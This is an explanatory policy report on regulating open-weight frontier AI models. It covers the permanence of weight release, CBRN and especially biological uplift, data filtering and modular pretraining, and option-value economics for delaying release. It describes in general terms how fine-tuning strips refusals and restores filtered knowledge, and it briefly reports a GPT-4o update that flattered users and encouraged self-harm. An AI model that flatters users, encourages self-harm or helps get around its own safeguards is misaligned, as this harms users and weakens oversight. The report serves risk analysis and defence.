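# Regulating open-weight frontier AI models that cannot be recalled, and the case for banning release on demonstrated CBRN uplift

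## Open-weight models and the danger at issue

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a hosted service, such as a chat site or a programming interface. By 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only months, and people in government and industry now argue over whether some models are too dangerous to publish. The most serious worry is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

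### What weights are, and what holding them allows

A language model converts text into numbers, combines them layer by layer with other numbers called weights, and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. To train the model, a developer runs it on real text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. The developer repeats this over trillions of fragments on thousands of specialised chips. A shorter round of training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, and developers usually train it to decline dangerous requests at this stage. This adjusts the same weights, so they store both the model's knowledge and its tendency to refuse.

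Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. It costs far less than training a new model and can change a model a great deal. The Chinese company Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the new model scored 54.4 per cent in the company's own tests on ExploitBench, which measures attacks on hardened software, against 24.4 per cent for the old one. Z.ai has far more money and skill than most people who download a model, so the example shows what experts can do with fine-tuning. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also fine-tune a model, whether to suit it to a hospital's records or to a purpose its developer would never have allowed.

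People often call such releases "open source", a software term for programs whose human-readable code is public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most frontier releases leave out the training data and the tools used for training, so they should only be called "open-weight". (Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety.) Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, describes those missing inputs as arguably the true source code of an advanced system. Someone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model but cannot find out what it was trained on. Some developers use the permissive licences common in software, and others write their own.

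A developer that keeps a model's weights private can decide who uses the model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting software flaws. The developer can also watch for abuse, ban accounts, screen requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, fix a weakness for every user at once, or withdraw the model altogether. The US government once ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models, then reversed the order. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports that the episode unnerved executives in the American AI industry.

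None of this binds someone who has downloaded the weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, counts this independence among the real benefits of openness, because users can keep data private, adapt the model to a task, and build on something no provider can change or discontinue. The same independence lets a user remove the refusals, pass copies on, and run the model where nobody monitors it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer may publish a repaired version, but, as Tse and colleagues note, it helps only where people choose to install it.

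Running the largest frontier models takes racks of expensive chips, so having the weights is not enough to use them. Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier, the risk of deliberate misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This barrier may not last long. In August 2025 Epoch AI, an independent research group, found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less, a result listed in its *Open-weight models*.

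### Who publishes frontier weights

Most of the capable open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Developers measure a model's size in parameters, which in practice means the number of its weights. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, meaning used to process any one word fragment. At one byte per weight, a common compressed format, the full model takes up 2.8 terabytes. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* puts DeepSeek's largest model at 1.6 trillion parameters. The investor Tunguz (2026) gives 2.4 trillion for Qwen 3.8 and 975 billion for Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines. GLM-5.3 is smaller, with 753 billion parameters, 40 billion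 of them active, and Z.ai has also published a 320-billion-parameter version, GLM-5.3 Flash.

Western companies have also released open-weight models. Paris-based Mistral released a trillion-parameter model in late October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and pitched it as an American alternative to the Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026).

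A developer can finish a model and wait before publishing its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it held the weights back for two weeks of testing and strengthening because it judged the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During those weeks, the company still had every control that a closed developer has.

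### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI, Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) all measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. Broadly, each estimates how many months earlier closed models performed about as well as a given open model. Their estimates range from about three to about eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) names the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembles, and the lag given below for GLM-5.2 is the time between their release dates and its own.

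| Source | Date | Ability tested | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | Leading open models | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | Leading open models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
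| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer simulations. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months.

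Whether the gap is closing depends on the measure. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capability fell, while Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag rose from about three months to four. A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. CAISI found that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, yet the two were nearly level on a set of graduate-level science questions, at 92.9 and 91.4. By August Z.ai was reporting 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3, close to Mythos Preview's score in the spring. ExploitBench is only one test, though, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 further behind on a broader index.

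Keeping weights closed would not necessarily delay misuse by the length of any of these lags. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of release, distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time a particular actor needs to find an adequate substitute, and both of those from an attack that someone actually carries out. A group with a stolen account on a closed service may not have to wait for an open model, while another group may have the open model for a year and never get it to do anything useful.

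The evidence on biology is much thinner. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but the test did not measure accuracy. The closest thing to a current estimate is an evaluation by the safety organisation SaferAI, which put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on cyber and biological tasks, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

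Older results are consistent with this. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open model, gpt-oss-120b, on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting needed for laboratory biology. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI also trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a determined misuser could do with it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version performed worse than o3, a closed model which was itself below the company's threshold for high biological risk. The most reasonable guess is that open models lag by months in biology too, but nobody has measured that lag as carefully as the one in cyber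 capability.

### Why the argument is mostly about biology

The four kinds of CBRN weapon differ in what they take to make and the harm they can do. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a large industrial effort can produce and which governments and inspectors track closely, so even excellent advice is not enough to build one. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It takes less skill to make and would kill far fewer people than a nuclear blast, and its main effects are contamination, fear and the cost of cleaning up. Chemical weapons kill the people they reach, so the harm grows with the quantity made and the means of spreading it. An international treaty restricts many of the ingredients. In 1995, a sect with money and trained chemists killed more than a dozen people in a sarin attack on the Tokyo underground. A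 biological weapon uses a living agent or a toxin. If the agent is contagious, a small release can in principle grow into an epidemic far from where it began. The equipment and materials overlap with those of ordinary medicine and research.

This makes biology the field in which a model's help might matter most. Better advice changes little when the obstacle is obtaining material, but it might change a good deal when knowledge and laboratory skill make up more of the obstacle. Biology is also hard to police by other means. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) observes that biological and digital artefacts are far harder to account for than fissile material, around which governments built their existing verification systems. The same review stresses that physical execution still separates digital assistance from real experimental capability, though it expects automated laboratories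 to weaken that barrier. It also warns that suppressing the capability indiscriminately would set back vaccines, diagnostics and disease surveillance, which are themselves defences.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. That doubt remains for the 2026 models. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, summarises the companies' ratings. Anthropic put safeguards on Opus 4.8 because of evidence that it could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons, but rates it below the threshold for helping experts pursue new ones. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 "High" in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind rates Gemini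 3 Pro above its alert level for CBRN but below its critical level.

Those ratings are for closed models, to which developers can add monitoring and filters. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026. If open models trail in biology by about as much as they do elsewhere, weights of comparable ability will be public around the end of the year, if they are not already. The proposed categorical ban would forbid releasing the weights of any model with demonstrated CBRN uplift, whatever the benefits of that particular release. Uplift is demonstrated when tests show that people do better at tasks involved in making CBRN weapons with the model than without it.

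## What publishing weights makes permanent

Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot make the model closed again afterwards. The word "irreversible" covers several different losses, though, not all of them complete. More exactly, publication is irreversible with respect to a person if nothing the developer does later can stop that person from running the model as it was when they copied it. By this definition, a release becomes irreversible one download at a time, so taking a model down can still have some effect, although copies of a well-known model spread quickly.

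### Five kinds of control

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can recall the model, choose who uses it, monitor how they use it, apply fixes for every user and keep its safeguards in place.

The first thing a developer loses by publishing a model's weights is the power to recall it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version, which removed the faulty one for everybody. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss, but it had no way to reach the copies on other people's machines. A developer in this position cannot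 recall any existing copy, though it keeps some influence over people who do not have one yet.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer choose who uses it, but other companies can still refuse some users. Someone who rents chips to run a large model, or pays a firm that hosts one, depends on a supplier that can turn them away. But there are many such suppliers with different rules, and anyone with enough hardware of their own does not need them.

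Developers who publish weights lose nearly all sight of how people use the model, and after an incident they cannot trace the misuse back to its source. Researchers can recover a little of this information by building identifying marks into the weights, or by comparing the weights of different models to work out which descends from which. Casper and colleagues cite work that reconstructed a family tree of models from the weights alone. These methods generally require a suspect model to examine, so they are better suited to studying how models spread, or enforcing licences, than to catching a plot in progress. Closed developers do see customers' requests, though Tse and colleagues note that they have only a narrow view of what customers end up doing.

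A developer that publishes a model's weights only partly loses the ability to fix faults, because it can still publish a repair. When a flaw harms the users themselves, most of them have a reason to install the repair. Some will be slow, and a flaw in a popular model can cause linked failures across the many products that companies have built on it. But when the repair is a firmer refusal to help with weapons, the people it is meant to stop have every reason to keep the old version, so the developer loses the ability to fix deliberate misuse as completely as it loses the ability to recall the model.

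Users can run an open-weight model without the filters its developer runs alongside it. Refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove safeguards added after training. One person can do this for many others by sharing the altered copy. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that thousands of altered versions of advanced open models are publicly available. Still, the loss of safeguards is the only loss from publishing weights that a developer can reduce through its own work before release, if it can build a model that never acquires the dangerous knowledge.

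### Publication compared with theft, leaks and papers

Bengio and colleagues describe a range of levels of access to a model, from complete secrecy, through chat services and programming interfaces, to releasing the weights, code and data together. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* places the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers is still on the closed side of that boundary. The table shows what a developer can still do in each situation.

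| Situation | Recall | Choose users | See use | Force a fix | Keep safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes | Yes | Requests only | Yes | Mostly |
| Gated download | If recipients comply | At first | Very little | If recipients comply | If recipients comply |
| Theft | No | No | No | No | No |
| Public leak | No | No | Almost none | No | Only those built in earlier |
| Publication | No | No | Almost none | No | Only those built in earlier |

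Even hosted access has permanent effects. A company cannot take back an answer that a user has saved, and a rival can collect large numbers of answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic said in a July 2026 statement that distillation could bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. But a user of a hosted model keeps only the answers and loses access to the model when the company closes the account.

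In a gated download, the developer sends the weights only to people it has approved. This controls who receives the first copies, but the release is reversible only while every recipient is honest and careful. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly.

A thief gets the same power over the model as someone who downloads it lawfully, but may well keep the copy private. Theft is therefore likely to put a model in the hands of one capable group, while publication gives it to everyone. Bengio and colleagues point out that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and that a stolen model may come without any of the precautions a developer takes before an open release. They knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they doubt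 that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Keeping weights closed therefore preserves control only if the developer's security holds. If a thief or an employee posts the weights publicly, the result is technically the same as publication, but nobody has legal permission to use the model, so reputable companies and hosting sites have good reason to avoid it.

Like a scientific paper, published weights cannot be recalled, and the publisher cannot choose who uses them or see how they are used. But a paper only gives information, which the reader must understand and apply, while a model can also answer follow-up questions, adapt its advice to the user's equipment and look for the mistake when something goes wrong. Leaving a dangerous detail out of a model's training data also gives less assurance than leaving it out of a paper, because users can add material to the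 model later.

### Cases that seem to be exceptions

A model's size may keep most people from running it now, but it does not make the release reversible, because the weights are easy to store. Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive that costs far less than the chips needed to run it. Someone without those chips can rent them for a short time or keep a copy of the model until hardware gets cheaper.

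Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, who will not search for long. A determined person can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. A government might order companies to delete their copies, but it could not enforce the order against holders it did not know about. Takedowns are therefore useful mainly in the first days after release and against casual misusers.

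Licences that forbid misuse rely on legal enforcement. They can influence companies, universities and hosting services, which have reputations and assets to lose, but they are unlikely to deter someone already planning mass murder. The developer would also have to discover a breach before it could sue, and publishing the weights removes most of its means of detecting one.

Obsolescence is a harder case, because the copies survive but matter less over time. Once better models are freely available, an old one adds little to what a misuser could do anyway, so its marginal risk falls towards zero. But its absolute capability stays the same. If it could help someone with a dangerous task in 2026, it will still be able to in 2030, unless something outside the model has changed, such as the availability of a vaccine. Bengio and colleagues warn that each release in a series may look acceptable compared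 with the one before it, while the total risk grows substantially.

### How long safeguards last

Safeguards added after training are weak because they mostly leave the underlying capability in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, cites work that describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Researchers have tried to strengthen safeguards with tamper-resistant training. Some simulate tampering during training so that the model learns to stay safe after it. Others try to disrupt the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, or to erase what it has learned about them (unlearning). The designers of these methods often report strong resistance, but Casper and colleagues found that other teams consistently measured much less, and that the methods that resisted tampering longer tended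 to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. They leave open whether any method applied after training can remove knowledge deeply enough.

The strongest results so far come from filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents on weapons-relevant biology. They used a list of key terms to flag suspect documents. In the stricter version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In the milder version, they used a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to review the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing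 power used for training.

To measure the effect, the team used multiple-choice questions on harmless topics that stand in for weapons knowledge. Such tests can mislead, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, while guessing among four options should score 25. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

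The team then trained the filtered models further on the kind of material it had removed. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million word fragments, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a very large amount in absolute terms. They think a misuser's main difficulty would be finding good material rather than paying for computing power, and note that a set of harmless stand-in documents and test questions cost its makers over $200,000. They do not know how much harder it would be to assemble truly dangerous material.

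A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and put them to models with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Adding a safeguard after training lowered their performance, but no combination of defences withstood the strongest attack the researchers tried.

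It is not clear how much this limit matters. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring about a novice, who may need help understanding the passage and applying it. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search the literature better than beginners do. A model trained on a subject may likewise find and combine sources that a filtered one would miss. If so, filtering would still help even when the model can search the web. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

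Later experiments suggest that filtering works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. They filtered out word fragments instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the knowledge they wanted to keep. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. The filtered model scored around chance on two medical examinations, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. It could also still learn to refuse medical questions, which addresses the worry that a model must understand a danger to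 decline to help with it.

Even when data filtering has a larger effect, that effect may not last. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences, excluding those from viruses. Developers usually publish the weights of such specialised biological models. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins while largely preserving their performance on other proteins, and this gap grew with model size. But someone with the missing data and modest computing power could restore almost all of the lost performance. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that data is the main obstacle. The effect of filtering seems to last about as long as the removed data stays hard to get, so filtering should do more to limit the spread of scarce knowledge than of knowledge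 in public databases.

Filtering can also fail from the start. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss, and they suspect that its success depends heavily on how a developer does it. They also find that it works less well on narrow scientific topics and general tendencies such as abusiveness than on whole fields of knowledge.

Filtering also removes knowledge from legitimate users. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from everyone else. Training separate models for different users would solve this but would be far too expensive at the frontier. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same result from a single training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic. They gave each layer of the model a large core and several small modules,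 one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, the virology module always learns from the text, while the core learns from it only part of the time. As a result, virology knowledge collects mostly in its own module, and the developer can delete that module and leave the rest of the model working.

They measured success with a "compute ratio". A ratio of 0.6 on virology, for example, means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through its training. A ratio of 1 means it has lost nothing. In a small trial on children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. When they deleted the module for one story topic, the ratio on that topic fell to 0.61, compared with 0.65 with filtering.

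The team then trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting modules again worked about as well as filtering, and it resisted attempts to restore the knowledge better than unlearning did. The modular method did best when the team left half of the training data unlabelled. Filtering then let much of the sensitive material through, and the ratio on subjects that should have been missing was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the modular method. This was apparently because unlabelled text on a subject still mostly changed that subject's module. The difference could matter in practice, since nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

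Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights, and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted laboratories. The developer would have to delete the modules rather than switch them off, because anyone with the weights could switch them on again. This is among the more promising ideas for reconciling open release with safety, and Anthropic's July statement mentions it as such. It is untried in real products, and Anthropic says it has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. The researchers tested the method's resistance only against a misuser with limited means, and they do not know how the later training that turns a model into an assistant would affect the separation. Where dangerous and useful knowledge overlap heavily, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by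 any method.

The main doubt about these results is scale. The largest language model tested had 6.9 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 has more than a hundred times as many. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, which is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues point out that their bigger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones. A filtered frontier model could therefore fall far behind an unfiltered one and still be capable enough to worry about. Filtering probably makes misuse usefully harder, but nobody has shown that it would keep a frontier model harmless once the weights are public.

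### Dangers discovered after release

Developers decide whether to publish a model's weights based on tests, which measure only what testers manage to get out of the model at the time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A model may therefore be released with an ability that nobody finds until later.

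An open model may also gain abilities after release, although its published weights never change. Casper and colleagues call the gap between what a model does in standard tests and what people could get from it with simple changes a "capability overhang". They cite experiments from 2025 in which a little extra training, and more time to reason about each problem, raised a model's performance well above what its developer had advertised. Many open models were released before researchers worked out such techniques, so their developers could not have tested for them. Better software for searching the literature or controlling laboratory equipment could have a similar effect. Filtering the training data is only a partial protection, because models can sometimes infer things from scattered, harmless pieces of that data, and researchers cannot yet predict when.

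Developers do not always look for the overhangs they could find. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing, before release, what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. For the others, the public could not tell how far the reported abilities fell short of even the worst case that methods at the time could reveal.

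A developer that has published a model's weights cannot stop people who already have copies from using a dangerous ability discovered after release, whereas the developer of a closed model can still act. Holding the weights back for a few months gives testers time to find some of these abilities, but not those that depend on techniques nobody has invented yet.

The danger from abilities discovered after release has limits. The known examples concern general reasoning, not weapons. A technique that improves an old model will usually improve newer ones more, so by the time someone unlocks a dangerous ability in a model from 2026, people seeking to misuse it may have better models to choose from. Late discovery matters most if governments or developers have meanwhile stopped publishing stronger models, because the old weights would still be in circulation and later restrictions could not reduce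 what people can do with them.

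## How permanence changes the decision to release

Because a developer cannot undo publication, waiting keeps both choices open, which is useful if the developer expects to learn more about the model in the meantime. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s, starting with decisions about land and forests.

### The value of keeping an option

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land when development is permanent and its consequences will become clearer with time. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that the common method of comparing the average outcome of each choice and picking the better one leads to irreversible decisions too often, even when the decision-maker is not averse to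 risk.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the error with a forest that could become farmland. An owner who clears the forest now gets only the crops. An owner who waits can find out whether the forest contains something like valuable genetic material, then decide whether to keep it or clear it. A comparison of averages undervalues waiting because it assumes that the owner who waits must preserve the forest forever, whatever they find. The correction applies only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The same reasoning counts against permanent restrictions, because waiting is worth more than committing to preserve the forest for good as long as farming might turn out to be the better use.

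Economists call this correction quasi-option value. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) define it as the value of waiting when new information is expected, minus the value of waiting when it is not. It works like a notional tax on the irreversible choice. They were correcting an economist who had confused this amount with the whole advantage of waiting over acting. Quasi-option value is never negative, but waiting can still be a mistake, as Arrow and Fisher had acknowledged, because the benefits lost through delay may be larger. Later work found that the effect is less general when people can choose any amount of development, but publishing a set of weights is all or nothing, so the original result applies.

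Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, applied the idea to regulation. His Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle says that when regulators face an irreversible harm and do not know how large or likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. For AI models, the public gives up the benefits of open weights for as long as the weights stay private. Sunstein has a separate principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. He supports it partly because he thinks people underestimate how much catastrophic losses matter, even in terms of expected value. CBRN weapons fall under both principles. He also warns that eliminating the worst case sometimes causes more serious problems than it solves.

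### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose publishing a model's weights brings benefits of 10 in the first year and 90 in later years. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publication also causes harm of 500, 100 of it in the first year. The developer can publish now, or spend a year on a test that always identifies a dangerous model. The table gives the expected value of each choice, and of publishing now if the developer could recall the model after a year.

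| Choice | First year | Later years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 − 5 | 90 − 20 | 75 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if safe | 0 | 95% of 90 | 85.5 |
| Publish now, if recall were possible | 10 − 5 | 95% of 90 | 90.5 |

Publishing now is worth 75, which is the benefits of 100 minus the expected harm of 25. Waiting gives up the first year's benefits but avoids all of the harm, so it is worth 85.5. If the developer could withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, publishing now would be worth 90.5 and there would be no reason to wait. The benefits, the harm and the odds are the same in every row, so waiting is the better choice only because release cannot be undone.

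In this example, the quasi-option value is 20.5, the difference between the value of waiting with the test and without it. A developer that waited a year and learned nothing would still publish, for benefits of 90 less expected harm of 25, or 65. With the test, waiting is worth 85.5. Subtracting the 10 lost through delay from the quasi-option value leaves waiting ahead of publishing immediately by 10.5.

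Recall is this valuable only because most of the harm comes late. If the whole 500 came in the first year, recall would add nothing, and waiting would be better even for a closed model. With weapons, the first clear sign that a model is dangerous might be an attack. A developer's control over a closed model is more useful against misuse that builds gradually, or that monitoring can catch in preparation, than against a single sudden disaster.

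### When waiting stops paying

In this example, publishing now is better than waiting if the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 2.4 per cent, because the benefits lost during the year then exceed the value of the test. At 1 per cent, for instance, publishing now is worth 95 and waiting is worth 89.1.

The decision also depends on how accurate the test is. If it detects fewer than about 49 per cent of dangerous models, the developer does better to release immediately, because too many dangerous models would still reach the public after the year's delay. Even if a test detected every dangerous model, the lost benefits would outweigh the harm prevented if it wrongly flagged more than about 12 per cent of safe ones.

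Waiting also stops being worthwhile if there is more than a 42 per cent chance that someone else will cause the same harm anyway, for example with another developer's model. Above 82 per cent, publishing is the better choice even for a model that the test has shown to be dangerous. Both thresholds assume the harm can happen only once. If a second dangerous model makes a second attack possible, the existence of the first is a much weaker justification for publishing the second.

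Each of these limits comes from changing one number while holding the others fixed, but several smaller changes can together make publishing now better than waiting. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, the test catches 70 per cent of dangerous models, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the harm happens anyway. None of these figures crosses its own limit, yet publishing now is worth 80 and waiting about 78.7.

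A larger harm, by contrast, strengthens the case for waiting, and biological weapons could do far more harm than the example assumes. If the harm were 50,000 instead of 500, waiting would be the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeded 0.02 per cent. Nobody can measure a probability that small for a new model, so the decision would depend largely on how bad an outcome the developer was willing to imagine. Any argument from expected harm has this problem, whichever side it favours.

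The value of waiting usually shrinks as evidence comes in, so this reasoning does not require a developer to delay release forever. If a year's testing would catch 80 per cent of dangerous models and finds nothing wrong, the chance of danger falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Even a perfect test would then not justify another year's delay with the same drawbacks. Option value therefore supports a delay with a plan for learning something, but only until the developer has carried out that plan.

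### Learning from tests and learning from use

In the example so far, the developer learns about the danger from a test. But some facts about a technology emerge only when people use it, and then delay may just postpone the discovery. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. They think research can usually reveal environmental harm without any development.

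Economists who have modelled AI differ on how quickly society should adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that adoption should start slowly and then speed up. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that society discovers harms only through real use, and that more use makes discovery more likely. This favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

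Irreversibility still makes a large difference in Gans's model. For example, suppose a technology brings benefits of 1 in each of two periods, and damage of 5 in each if it proves harmful, with the second period discounted by 10 per cent. Full adoption is worthwhile up to a 32 per cent chance of harm if society can abandon the technology after the first period, but if it cannot, immediate full adoption is best only up to about 12 per cent. At somewhat higher risks, Gans finds that it is best to start with partial adoption, because this yields some information and commits society to less.

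A developer cannot publish a small part of a model's weights in this way, but it can first offer the model through a hosted service. Suppose, in the worked example, that a year of hosted access brings half of the first year's benefits and allows a tenth of its harm. If the developer then publishes the model only when it has proved safe, the plan is worth 90, almost as much as publishing the model and being able to recall it. The developer may learn less from hosted access than from open release, because it never sees what people would do with altered weights. It can learn some of this through worst-case testing, in which it alters the model as a capable misuser might.

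*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning through both use and time. It argues for a cap on how fast a company may scale up a technology, which the regulator loosens or tightens as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company knows or how far its interests differ from the public's. Going slower than the cap does no damage in their model, because the company keeps the option of stopping. For open weights, the nearest equivalent might be a limit on how much more capable each new open model could be than the last. A developer could then see how people used one model before publishing a stronger one, although it could not undo any release.

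Koh and Sanguanmoo add that waiting can make a technology safer as well as better understood, because it gives governments and researchers time to prepare. For biology, time to prepare may be the more important reason to wait. A year might be enough to stockpile a treatment or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, even if nobody learned anything new about the model.

Companies already have their own reasons to time their releases. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models releases as options to explain the pattern of long quiet periods, bursts of small reversible updates, and rarer changes that are harder to undo. But a company weighs its own profits and reputation, while much of the harm from a weapon built with its model's help would fall on people it has no dealings with. Its decision about when to wait may therefore not serve the public interest.

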